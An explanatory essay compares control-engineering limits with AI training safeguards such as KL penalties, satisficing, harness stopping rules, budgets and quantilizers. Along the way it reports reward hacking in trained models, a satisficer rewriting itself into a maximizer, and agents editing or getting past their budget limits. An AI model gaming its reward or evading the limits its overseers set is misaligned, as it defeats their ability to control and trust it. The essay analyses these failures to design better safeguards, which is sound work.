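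The penalty can also preserve abilities that the reward ignores. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained language models to favor one side of disagreements over values, such as individualism against collectivism. After the same number of training steps, models with a lighter penalty were worse at taking the opposite side when instructed to. Under the formula, a slight preference in the reward can become a very strong one in the model. If two views start equally common and their rewards differ by only 0.1, the favored view appears 88 percent of the time at β = 0.05 and over 99 percent of the time at β = 0.02.

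### How far it holds back rare behavior

Proponents also value the penalty because it limits how common a rare behavior can become. If a model has moved no more than 0.1 nats from the reference model, a behavior with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 can appear in at most 2.3 percent of its responses. At 1 nat the limit is 16 percent. But Ziegler and colleagues let their models move by 6 nats in one task and 10 in another, for continuations of only 24 tokens (words or parts of words). At 6 nats the same behavior could appear in 72 percent of responses, and at 10 nats in all of them. Even a behavior that starts at one in a billion could reach about 52 percent at 10 nats. The limit falls slowly for rarer behaviors because the divergence needed to make a behavior common grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

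A designer who knows the range of possible rewards can get a much stronger guarantee. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by D, the best policy never makes a response more than exp(D/β) times as common as it was before training. With a range of 9 and β = 2, that factor is 90, so a one-in-a-billion behavior stays below one in ten million. The guarantee fails if a flaw in the reward produces scores outside the expected range. At β = 2, raising the hack's reward from 10 to 20 raises its probability from 0.9 percent to 57 percent, and a reward of 30 raises it to 99.5 percent. The danger is greatest when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than they would be under a bell curve.

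If the reference policy gives a response a probability of exactly zero, no reward can raise it, because zero times anything is zero. Kappen and Todorov use this to rule out physically impossible jumps. A language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so the rule excludes nothing. But a very low probability has nearly the same effect in practice, because training can reinforce only the responses that the model actually produces. A response with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ will not turn up in two million samples, while a hack with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would turn up about 200 times even if the model never changed.

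The penalty offers much less protection against a hack that is already common in the original model's output. When Ziegler's team trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles, the model learned to copy whole sentences, an easy way to be accurate that the people comparing summaries rewarded. The share of summaries that began with the article's first three words rose from 10 percent in the original model to 78 percent in the trained one. A shift of that size requires a divergence of about 1.25 nats. At the team's setting of β = 0.1, the resulting penalty is an eighth of a point, on a reward scale with a standard deviation of 1. Jaques and colleagues had the same trouble training a network to design drug-like molecules. The network scored well by producing long chains of carbon, an element the original network already used heavily, and the researchers had to add separate penalties to stop it.

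An accident at OpenAI shows that a model can write fluently and still behave badly. During one of Ziegler's experiments, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. As a result, training pushed the model toward the lowest-rated text while keeping it close to natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, though still fluently. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

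The penalty also holds back good behavior. The numbers in the table would be the same if the response were a brilliant proof instead of a hack. Kappen, Gómez and Opper studied a game in which hunters can each catch a hare alone or work together to catch a stag. The best policy sent the hunters after separate hares when the penalty for departing from random movement was heavy, and had them cooperate when it was lighter. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) argues that keeping a language model close to a reference can be useful but also suppresses valuable improvements. Some developers have dropped the penalty when training models to reason.

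### Where the likeness to control effort ends

No theorem gives the KL penalty a gain margin like the LQR's, because nobody has an equation for how the world responds to a language model. An error in the scale of the reward is the closest equivalent to an actuator of the wrong strength, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In the example, doubling the rewards at β = 1 raises the probability of the hack from 45 percent to 99.98 percent, and halving them lowers it to 0.9 percent.

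A KL penalty is also much smaller for large changes than a penalty on squared effort. For small changes in the probability of a hack, the two nearly agree, because the KL divergence is close to the square of the change divided by twice the variance, as in the Gaussian case. If that formula held for large changes, the KL divergence for always hacking would be about 5,000 nats, but it is actually 9.2. An LQR's penalty keeps growing with the size of the push, while a language model can adopt a bad behavior completely for a modest, fixed penalty.

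The size of the KL penalty has little to do with the damage an action does, either. Suppose an agent's reference policy issues a disk-erasing command in one of every million attempts at some task. Making that command a thousand times as common adds only 0.006 nats to the KL divergence.

The largest difference is in what counts as noise. Kappen gives the example of a drunken spider that can go home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. A sober spider should take the bridge because it is shorter, but a drunk one should walk around because it might fall off the bridge. The spider's noise is physical, and it both creates the danger and determines how heavily control is penalized. In a language model, the "noise" is the model's own probability distribution, which depends on its training text and on how developers choose to sample from it.

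Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, made their reference models less random by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that makes likely words more likely and unlikely words rarer. For some tasks, they lowered it from 1 to 0.7. If a hack depends on a single choice between two words, that change can raise the KL divergence of a model that always hacks from 9.2 to 13.2 nats, even though the hack is just as harmful as before.

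The KL penalty therefore depends on how likely the model already was to give each answer. A model that gives the right answer only once in 10,000 times has to move 9.2 nats to give it every time. A model that is equally likely to give an honest answer or a flattering one has to move only 0.69 nats to flatter every time. A different measure of distance would give different values, but no measure based only on the model's probabilities can distinguish honesty from flattery.

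## The case for tolerating error within a band

A penalty on effort makes a controller push less, but the controller still responds to every error, however small. An LQR responds to an error of a thousandth of a degree with a thousandth of the push it applies for a whole degree. Engineers who want a controller to leave small errors alone give it a *dead band*, a range of error within which it does nothing.

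A household thermostat works in much the same way. If the heater came on whenever the reading fell below 20°C and went off whenever it rose above, it would switch constantly, so an ordinary thermostat might turn the heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C. In between, it leaves the heater as it is, so at 20°C the heater is on if the room is warming and off if the room is cooling. Engineers call this *hysteresis*, which means the output depends on the recent past as well as the present reading.

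Suppose the room warms by 1°C a minute with the heater on and cools by 0.5°C a minute with it off. With a band of 2°C, the heater is on for two minutes and off for four, which makes 10 cycles an hour. With a band of 0.2°C, it is on for 12 seconds and off for 24, which makes 100 cycles an hour. Accepting ten times as much variation cuts the switching to a tenth, which reduces wear on relays and compressors. The wider band doesn't save heat, because the heater is on a third of the time in both cases.

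### What a dead band costs

With a proportional controller, a dead band leaves a permanent error. The heated room described earlier settled at 17°C with the dial at 20. If the same controller ignores the first degree of error and responds only to the rest, the room settles at 16.2°C.

Tolerating error saves effort only on a plant that stays put or comes back by itself. On an unstable plant, a dead band can increase the effort. For the plant dx/dt = x + u with the LQR gain of 2.41 and no disturbances, the error and the push both decay to zero. If the controller ignores errors up to 0.1 and responds only to the excess, the error settles at 0.17, and the controller must push with a force of 0.17 indefinitely to hold it there.

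Integral control causes a different problem when a valve sticks. Suppose a controller is set to hold a flow at 50 percent, and friction keeps the valve still until the command is 2 points away from the valve's position. The valve then jumps to the commanded position. If the valve rests at 49, the controller keeps adding up the error until the command reaches 51. The valve jumps to 51, the flow is now too high, and the command falls until the valve jumps back to 49. If the command moves by half a point a minute for each point of error, this cycle takes eight minutes and repeats indefinitely. Halving the integral gain doubles the length of the cycle but doesn't reduce the size of the swings. Loose gears also have a dead band, because the motor must take up the slack before the load moves, and they can cause similar swings under integral control.

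An engineer who accepts that the flow will stay one point off permanently can stop the valve from cycling by setting the controller not to add up errors of one point or less. This setting is a dead band in the controller, and it can end an oscillation that a dead band in the machinery started.

### Learning from noise

Dead bands matter more for an *adaptive controller*, which learns by changing its own gains while it runs. A simple version raises its gain at a rate equal to the square of the measured error, on the assumption that the gain is high enough once the error is gone. But if the sensor adds a fast ripple of height 0.1, the measured error never settles at zero. Its square averages 0.005, so the gain keeps rising slowly. On the unstable plant with a delay of 0.1, the loop fails at a gain of about 15.1. A controller that starts with a gain of 3 reaches that level after roughly 2,400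 time units, and it seems to work well for nearly all of that time.

In *Bounded Error Adaptive Control*, Peterson and Narendra (1982) prevented this *parameter drift* with a *dead zone*. The controller keeps acting on small errors but stops adjusting its gains when the error is no larger than the disturbance could produce. They proved that every signal in the loop then stays bounded, provided the designer knows a limit on the size of the disturbance.

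In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and colleagues (1985) showed how serious the drift could be. They took standard adaptive controllers designed for a plant with one state variable and simulated them on a plant with two additional state variables, whose dynamics were fast and well damped. A steady command and a small oscillating disturbance were enough to make the gains drift until the loop became unstable. They concluded that engineers could not trust the adaptive algorithms of the time on plants with unmodeled dynamics like these.

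A dead zone that is too narrow hardly helps. In the example, a dead zone half the height of the ripple slows the drift by only 6 percent, because most of the squared error comes from the peaks. A dead zone that is too wide stops the controller from adapting when it needs to. Choosing the width is even harder when the designer has overlooked parts of the plant, because the errors they cause grow with the controller's signals, so the designer can't state a fixed bound in advance.

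Training on human preferences has a similar weakness. Under a weak KL penalty, a slight difference in reward can make one of two views dominate, even if the difference is smaller than the reward model's error. A dead zone that ignored such differences would prevent this. It would do little about reward hacking, where the gain in proxy reward is often large.

### Agents that settle for enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for accepting any result above a set threshold instead of seeking the best one. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) turns this idea into a rule for a learning agent. The agent tries actions at random while none has an average reward above the threshold. Once it finds one that does, it stops searching and keeps choosing the best action it knows. If the threshold is 0.6 and the agent finds an action worth 0.65, it may never discover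 another worth 0.9. But if no action can reach the threshold, the agent searches forever, so the designer needs to know roughly what reward is achievable, much as Peterson and Narendra's designer needs to know the noise.

A designer can also cap the reward itself, but the result depends heavily on whether the cap applies to the average or to each outcome. Suppose nine paperclips are enough. One agent accepts any plan whose *expected* number of paperclips is at least nine. It would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 paperclips, because the average is ten, even though the plan nearly always produces none. Another agent counts at most nine paperclips in each outcome and then takes the average. It values the gamble at 0.009, so it prefers to make nine paperclips.

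*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas, 2025) takes the idea from *homeostasis*, the way organisms keep temperature, hunger and other conditions within a healthy range, where too much is as harmful as too little. Pihlakas would give an AI agent many such goals, each with a target, and penalize the squared distance from each target. Missing one target by 10 would then add 100 to the penalty, while missing two targets by 5 each would add only 50 in total, so the agent does best by attending to whichever need is furthest from its target. Pihlakas expects an agent with all its needs met to stay idle, and to have little reason to resist when people change its targets. Pihlakas would limit safety goals too, because an agent with an unlimited safety goal might use all its resources to confirm that it was safe.

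For goals with no natural upper limit, such as saving money, Pihlakas recommends *concave* utilities, in which each extra unit adds less than the one before. Pihlakas also lists several unsolved problems. An agent that balances hunger and thirst too closely will run back and forth between food and water and get too little of both. A target the agent cannot reach will always be the furthest from being met, so the agent will give it all its attention unless something makes it give up.

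*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could follow goals of this kind. It used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each model on each task ten times, for 100 steps per run. In the simplest homeostatic task, a level drifted at random and the model chose how much to add at each step. The model earned one point for every unit it added, but whenever the level was more than 10 units from its target, it lost ten points for each unit of distance. Both models mostly kept the level near the target.

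With two levels to manage, GPT-4o mini sometimes far overshot a target. In one run it managed both levels for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one of them until it was 227 units above its target. In another run its additions grew to more than 300 units a step, and the level finished 10,978 units above a target of 100. At step 99 of that run, the model earned 325 points for what it added and lost nearly 110,000 for exceeding the target.

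Another task, which used concave rewards, had the model divide up to ten units per step between two totals and penalized it for letting them grow apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon began giving every unit to the first total, which reached 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. In the last step, the model gained about one point for the units it added and lost 460 for the imbalance. A hint that the totals needed to be balanced improved performance, but some runs still failed.

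Pihlakas and Kuriakose's experiment shows that a model can follow a description of a band for dozens of steps and then stop, even when its score makes the mistake obvious. It doesn't show a band failing as an objective, because the models only read about the rewards in the prompt and weren't trained on them. The runs are also poor evidence about current agents, since the paper gives no overall failure rates and much stronger models have since appeared.

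Jobst Heitzig and colleagues take a more mathematical approach with *aspiration-based* agents, which aim for a particular expected result and do not try to exceed it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an algorithm that first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could achieve from each state and after each action. The user then chooses an interval of acceptable totals within the range for the starting state. For each action, the algorithm shifts this interval to fit the range that the action allows, shrinking it if necessary. The agent chooses an action at random, with probabilities that keep the overall expected total within the current interval, and adopts that action's interval as its new goal.

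Suppose the goal is an expected total of exactly 8 deliveries. After action A the agent could achieve anything from 0 to 6, and after action B anything from 10 to 20. The algorithm gives A a target of 6 and B a target of 10, and the agent chooses each action half the time to average 8. A satisficer is the special case in which the interval's upper end is the highest possible total. Even then, shifting and shrinking the interval can later bring its upper end below the maximum, so the agent avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

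Usually, many policies meet the same aspiration, so the designer can use other criteria, such as caution, to choose among them. But an expected total of 8 could mean an even chance of 0 or 16, so the designer has to limit variation in the total separately. The algorithm also needs to know what each action makes possible, which is realistic in a small simulated world but much harder for an agent on the internet.

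### A band in the rule or in the objective

A thermostat's band directly determines when it acts. At 20°C, inside the band, the circuit doesn't switch the heater on or off, and it doesn't calculate whether doing so would be better. An AI agent's band is usually part of its objective, and the agent can still work out how best to achieve that objective.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning measures an agent's *drive*, the distance of its internal needs from their ideal values, and rewards any reduction in it. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) proves that an agent pursuing stability in this sense is maximizing its total discounted reward. The target limits how much reward the agent can gain, but the agent still looks for the policy that gains the most.

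Such an agent has the same incentive to make sure of success as the one told to paint a car pink. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an agent that keeps checking whether it has made ten paperclips. Asking for a range instead of an exact number does not remove the incentive. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 if a warehouse holds between 900 and 1,100 paperclips, and 0 otherwise. It counts them with a standard error of 40 and adds or removes paperclips until its estimate is 1,000. The stock then has a 98.8 percent chance of being in the band. Averaging two independent counts before adjusting the stock raises the chance to 99.96 percent, and averaging four raises it to 99.99994 percent. If the band is widened to between 800 and 1,200, a single count is enough for a 99.99994 percent chance,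 but another count would still help a little.

Pihlakas's squared penalty has no flat region. It is the same as the error term in the LQR, so unless effort is also penalized, the agent gains something from every correction, however small. Uncertainty adds an incentive to reduce variation, because the average squared error equals the squared distance between the average level and the target, plus the variance. An agent whose level is right on average can therefore still gain by making it steadier, and other people's unpredictable behavior may be one source of that variation. These gains are small near the target, which supports Pihlakas's expectation of mild behavior, but an agent with nothing else to do has no reason to ignore them.

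A threshold on expected utility avoids this problem. If the rule is to accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success, the agent has no need to improve on 95 percent. Arbital objects that such a rule permits mild plans but doesn't require them, because a plan with a 99.999999 percent chance also passes. The agent's behavior then depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, which the term "satisficing" doesn't specify.

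Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that this gap is dangerous in an agent that can rewrite itself. A maximizer of some utility will normally achieve at least as much of it as a satisficer. A satisficer can therefore usually reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer, and it may well do so if rewriting its code is easier than carrying out a complicated plan.

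A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer needs to become a maximizer to meet its goal. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her threshold. Holding out for ten would raise it to nine, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer, who would refuse the offer.

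The title of Armstrong's post overstates his argument. A satisficer doesn't prefer to become a maximizer if an ordinary plan also meets its threshold. Even Sally needs only to commit to refusing one prize, and she could go on satisficing in everything else. The weaker conclusion is still worrying, because the designer has no assurance that the agent will choose the ordinary plan if nothing in the rule favors it. Another commenter pointed out that, even without rewriting itself, a satisficer might build a machine to gather resources for it, and that the machine could carry on after the satisficer was satisfied.

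### Replies to the objection

A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed penalizing excess by setting utility to 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An agent that turned into a paperclip maximizer would then score 0 because it would make too many. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility. The upper limit does remove the reason to overproduce, but many extreme plans would still keep the number inside the band. Armstrong had also considered requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold at all times, but thought the agent might simply blind itself so that no news could lower its expectations.

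A penalty on effort deals with checking more directly. If each count in the warehouse reduces the reward by 0.001, the agent makes two counts and stops, because further counts could add no more than about 0.0004. A deadline also helps, since there is little point in building infrastructure that will be ready too late. *Superintelligence 12* mentions short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfill as ways to make such investments less attractive. A band and a penalty work better together than either does alone, because the band limits what the agent can gain from extra effort, so a small penalty is enough to outweigh that gain. But the penalty has to cover every way of becoming more certain, including posting guards around the warehouse as well as counting.

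Metoyer (2026) tested this combination in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, though with a simple learning agent in small grid worlds. In the main task, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It received a reward for finishing, and it also had needs to explore, pick things up and open doors. These needs grew over time, and the agent earned reward whenever it relieved them. Since this reward was the fall in total drive, the agent could earn at most 0.75 from its needs in one attempt, which was the drive it started with. Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero.

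Without the reset action, 71 of 80 training runs learned the task, compared with only 2 of 80 when the action was available. The objective still favored completing the task. On each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, the best route that used the reset once or twice and then reached the goal scored at least 1.46, while the trained agents averaged about 0.7. The agents also did not overuse the reset. At the slower of two rates of need growth, they chose it less often than chance, and their behavior stayed close to random. The easy relief from the reset seems to have kept the learning algorithm from finding the larger reward.

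In one version of the task, Metoyer varied the price of pressing the reset:

| Price per press | Runs that learned the task, out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 |

On the same version, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone, and all 20 succeeded with the needs but no reset action. The extra signal from the needs helped until the agent could satisfy them directly. A cap on reward therefore limits what an agent can gain by cheating, but does not ensure that it learns the task. When needs grew quickly, some agents without the reset action also got stuck repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. This kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, and the agents lost far more reward than they gained.

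A more direct answer to Bostrom and Armstrong is to put the band in the rule that decides whether to act, as a thermostat does. Language-model agents could benefit from such a rule. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists two relevant failures among their common ones: agents keep searching a topic after finding the key information, and a model assigned to check answers rejects ones that are already good enough.

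*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making such agents stop when more searching was pointless because the search tool had failed. The agents had eight actions to answer a question, and the researchers asked them after each search whether the result was useful. The agents whose judgments were recorded correctly called the broken tool's results useless at least 97 percent of the time, but most kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached five useless results in a row on 284 questions and then chose to answer only one of them. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

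Telling the agents about the limit on actions mostly made them answer at the last moment. Doubling the limit moved the smaller models' answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and they succeeded no more often when the tool was broken. A written instruction to answer after five useless results in a row worked only partly at best. The rule worked reliably only when the *harness*, the ordinary program that passes the model's actions to its tools, enforced it by allowing only an answer after the fifth useless result. Across a mixture of working and failing tools, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success from 50 to 60 percent. Some smaller models did just as well or better with a stated deadline, so the main advantage of enforcement was that the stopping point depended on the evidence and stayed the same when the deadline changed.

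This rule sets when an agent gives up on a tool, whereas the paperclip agent needs a rule for when it has done enough. The same design could serve both purposes, since a harness can end a task after one count as easily as after five failed searches. The agent can't count again if the harness doesn't allow it, however much it would gain from doing so. But someone still has to choose the limit. Zhang and colleagues set theirs at five using a separate set of questions, and a tool that recovered after six failures would need a higher one. The rule also relies on the agent's judgment of which results are useful. If developers trained an agent under the rule and rewarded longer searches, it could learn to call useless results useful. And a rule that ends the agent's actions does not stop programs the agent has already started, so the harness has to track those programs and end them too.

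## The case for hard limits, and what saturation does to a controller

A harness that refuses an agent's sixth search imposes a hard limit, or *cap*. An advantage of caps over penalties is that the designer doesn't have to guess how large a flaw in the agent's reward might be. Under a squared penalty, as shown earlier, an agent whose reward for an action is a thousand times too large does a thousand times as much of it as it would with the correct reward. A cap of 10 units limits the agent to 10 regardless of the size of the error. But the cap has no effect below 10, so an agent with a flawed goal can still do anything that fits under it.

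Engineers see caps mainly as a nuisance, because every actuator has one. The University of Illinois control lecture *Integrator Anti-windup* gives the examples of a motor that accepts at most 3 volts and a car whose wheels turn at most 30 degrees either way. Some limits apply to speed instead of size, such as a maximum of 130 degrees per second for an aircraft's wing surfaces. These limits cause the most trouble when the engineer designs the controller as if they did not exist.

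### Windup

Suppose an integral controller's actuator is already at its limit and the error stays at 1 for ten seconds. The controller acts on accumulated error, so it stores 10 units even though the actuator can't push any harder. Engineers call this build-up *windup*. If the plant needs no steady push once it reaches the set point, the total has to fall back to zero, and only an error in the opposite direction can reduce it. The plant therefore has to overshoot by 1 for ten seconds, by 2 for five seconds, or by some other combination that adds up to 10.

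Windup also makes a controller slow to reverse. If the command equals the stored total and the actuator can deliver at most 1 in either direction, then after the ten seconds the command is 10 but the actuator delivers only 1. If the error now switches to −1 and stays there, the command falls by one unit per second, so the actuator keeps pushing at full strength in the wrong direction for nine more seconds.

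One of the two standard remedies, *conditional integration*, stops adding up the error whenever the command is at or past the limit and the error would drive it further. In the example, the stored total stops at 1, so the push starts to weaken as soon as the error changes sign.

*Back-calculation* continuously drains the stored total while the actuator is at its limit. If v is the command, u is what the actuator delivers, e is the error and k is the integral gain, the stored total I changes at the rate

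dI/dt = k e + (u − v)/T.

When the actuator can deliver the command, u equals v and the last term disappears. Otherwise the term pulls the total back towards the limit, more strongly when T is smaller. With k = 1 and T = 0.5 seconds, the total settles at 1.5 instead of climbing to 10, and the command comes back within the limit 0.35 seconds after the error changes sign. If T is very small, a brief spike of noise in the command can erase a total that the controller needs.

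Neither remedy makes the actuator stronger. In the University of Illinois lecture's simulations of a motor commanded to speed up, anti-windup removes the large overshoot, but the motor still responds slowly because its voltage can't exceed the maximum. Windup can also affect AI training methods that adjust a penalty by adding up past violations.

### Errors that no controller can correct

On an unstable plant, a cap also creates a point of no return, such as the error of 1 mentioned earlier for the plant dx/dt = x + u with u between −1 and 1. The strongest possible correction to a positive error is u = −1, which gives

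dx/dt = x − 1.

From x = 0.9, a full push brings the error to zero after 2.3 time units. At x = 1, it only holds the error constant. From x = 1.1, the error grows despite the full push and reaches 3 after three time units. No choice of gains, effort weights or anti-windup can prevent this, because the calculation already assumes the strongest push available. Windup is more dangerous here than on a stable plant because the controller can't recover from an overshoot past −1.

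Doubling the actuator's limit moves the boundary from 1 to 2, but this gives the controller only 0.69 more time units to react, because an uncorrected error doubles in that time.

A limit on the actuator's speed creates a similar boundary. Let s = x + u be the rate at which the error grows. Then s changes at the rate s + du/dt. If the actuator can't change its push by more than 1 per time unit, s will keep rising once it exceeds 1, even if the actuator is strong enough to deal with the error eventually.

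Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of a 1989 lecture, complains that control engineers know these facts but don't always take them to heart. One example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft so unstable that flying it by hand would be like balancing a one-foot stick. At its worst, an uncorrected deviation would double about every 0.12 seconds. In simulations that limited the speed of the control surfaces, the aircraft followed small commands, though with a large overshoot. Once commands were large enough to reach the speed limit, a very slight increase beyond that made the aircraft diverge.

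### The Gripen crash of 1993

The Swedish fighter JAS 39 Gripen was about half as unstable as the X-29, according to Stein. Its computers kept it steady by moving the same control surfaces that the pilot used for steering. On 8 August 1993 a Gripen crashed during a display over central Stockholm. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by the Swedish accident investigation board (Statens haverikommission), reconstructs the flight from the aircraft's recorders.

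The pilot was coming out of a slow, steep left turn at a height of 270 meters and moved the stick right to level the wings. The stick briefly reached its limit, and the aircraft rolled about 20 degrees too far. The pilot corrected to the left and pushed the nose down, which drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed. The surfaces fell further and further behind the commands, and the pilot made the swings larger by reacting to the late movements. When the pilot then pulled the stick back hard, the stabilizing system was pushing in the same direction because of the delays. The nose rose faster than the surfaces could counter, and the aircraft stalled.

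The pilot lost control about 2.5 seconds after beginning to leave the turn. The pilot ejected unhurt, and the aircraft fell on an island in the city. About 15 people reported injuries, mostly minor.

An invented example shows how a speed limit becomes a delay. Suppose a control surface can move at 60 degrees per second, and the pilot asks it to swing 20 degrees each way once a second. A smooth swing that size needs a peak speed of 126 degrees per second. The surface instead moves back and forth at its maximum speed, reaches only 15 degrees each way, and lags the command by 0.115 seconds. If the pilot asks for 40 degrees, the surface still reaches only 15, and the lag grows to 0.19 seconds. That is 68 degrees of phase, more than the 60 the LQR guarantee covers. The surface also moves less than half as far as the pilot asked, which is outside the LQR's gain margin. A loop that is stable under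 gentle steering can therefore become unstable under vigorous steering, even if no part of it breaks.

Statens haverikommission concluded that the control system let the pilot give commands that the control surfaces could not keep up with. The developers had known that the aircraft could stall in this way, but they judged that no pilot would steer so violently. They based this partly on simulator tests, in which pilots moved the stick less than they did in real landings. The Gripen had a warning for surfaces moving at maximum speed, but the designers had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, and this one came on only after the aircraft had become uncontrollable. Earlier that year, evaluators had recommended changing the warning's threshold or removing it, because they found it distracting and had noticed no loss of handling when it came on.

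The same pilot had survived the crash of the first Gripen prototype in 1989, which the board also blamed on the control system. After the second crash, FlightGlobal reported, Saab added 11 software filters that limit the pilot's commands as the surfaces approach their maximum speed. That maximum speed stayed the same, but the controller no longer commanded the surfaces to exceed it.

### Clipped updates

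A common method of reinforcement learning has a speed limit of its own. *Proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, improves a policy through many small updates. Let ρ be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability before the update. Let A be the action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it turned out than the agent expected. PPO maximizes the average of

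min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A).

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearer endpoint. With ε at 0.2, a typical value, the agent gains nothing by making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely in one update, however large A is. It also gains nothing by cutting a bad action's probability below 0.8 times its old value.

*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relies on each PPO update leaving the policy near the previous one. But PPO doesn't limit the total change over many updates, because each update starts from where the last one ended. If an action becomes 20 percent more likely at every update, it is 9,100 times as likely after 50 updates, so a reward hack that began at 1 in 10,000 could reach 91 percent.

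Even the limit on a single update is loose. Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio past 1.2, but a change that favors one action can also raise the probability of another, and clipping doesn't bring that second ratio back down. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) used PPO to train a simulated one-legged robot with forward lean as its proxy reward, and the robot leaned forward and fell over instead of hopping.

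### Budgets

Developers can also cap the number of steps an agent takes, tokens it writes or tool calls it makes while it works. Each cap limits only what it counts. A step cap ensures that the agent eventually stops, but a single step can delete a database. A token cap limits how much the agent can reason and write, but a ten-token command can start a program that runs for a week. An agent capped at 50 tool calls can send 500,000 emails if each call runs a script that sends 10,000. A cap on emails sent or money spent limits the possible harm more directly, but the designer has to know in advance which quantities matter.

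Some caps on a measured cost are stricter than others. Suppose the limit is 1, and an agent incurs a cost of 100 in one task out of every hundred and no cost in the rest. Its average cost is 1, so it meets a cap on the average. It also meets a rule that at most 5 percent of tasks may exceed the limit, the kind of constraint that *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* imposes.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims for a stricter limit, one that a language model's responses exceed with probability zero. The method tracks the remaining safety budget as the model writes and, in the limiting case, assigns an infinite penalty to exceeding it. Any policy with a finite expected penalty must then stay within the budget, however high the reward for exceeding it. However, the limit applies only to measured harm, so a harmful response that is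 scored as harmless uses none of the budget.

A cap also depends on how well it is enforced. Stein describes the Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986, which was unstable at low power. The rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat, but no reliable hardware enforced them. On the night of the accident, the operators ran the reactor at 200 megawatts with only six to eight control rods in the core, although the rules required at least 30. They also disabled circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. When the power surged, the control system inserted the available rods at their maximum speed, which was too slow. Similarly, a budget doesn't reliably limit an AI agent that can edit the file containing it, and some agents have found ways past their limits.

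A well-enforced budget can still do harm if the task is unstable. Suppose an agent can answer 100 support requests an hour, and each unanswered request leads to one new request an hour because customers write again. This is the unstable plant from before, with 100 in place of 1. The agent can clear a backlog of 90 in about 2.3 hours, but a backlog of 110 keeps growing however well the agent works. A developer who sets such a cap needs to know how bad the starting situation can be before the agent can no longer recover, and to have someone ready to take over beyond that point.

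### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, lead author of *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, proposed a cap aimed at over-optimization. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, summarizes the idea, and she presented it at a workshop in 2016. A *quantilizer* starts with a reference policy, such as the range of things a person might do in the same situation. It ranks these actions by proxy reward and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction q. If q is 0.01 and the reference policy suggests 10,000 plans, the quantilizer picks at random among the best 100. A maximizer would take the top-scoring plan, whose high score is the most likely to come from a flaw in the proxy.

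This random choice leads to a simple bound on harm. The quantilizer keeps actions whose reference probabilities add up to q, then divides each probability by q so that they add up to 1. The other actions get a probability of zero, and an action on the borderline gets something in between. For every action a, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q.

Let h(a) be the harm that the action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

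Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(a) h(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. This bound doesn't depend on the proxy reward, so it holds however wrong the proxy is.

Suppose the reference policy takes a disastrous action once in a million decisions, at a cost of $10 million, and otherwise does no harm. Its expected harm is $10 per decision. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1,000 per decision, and it causes the disaster at most once in 10,000 decisions.

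The KL penalty gives much weaker protection against a rare hack than a quantilizer does. In the earlier example, with β = 2, a hack with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 became nearly certain when its reward reached 30. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses that hack at most 1 percent of the time, however high its reward. The quantilizer is safer because it limits the probability of each action separately, not because it stays especially close to the reference policy. Its KL divergence is ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats, and a policy that concentrated the same divergence on the hack could choose it 57 percent of the time.

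Taylor also showed that if no action may become more than 100 times as likely as it was, a quantilizer gets the most proxy reward possible. It gives the action with the highest proxy reward as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

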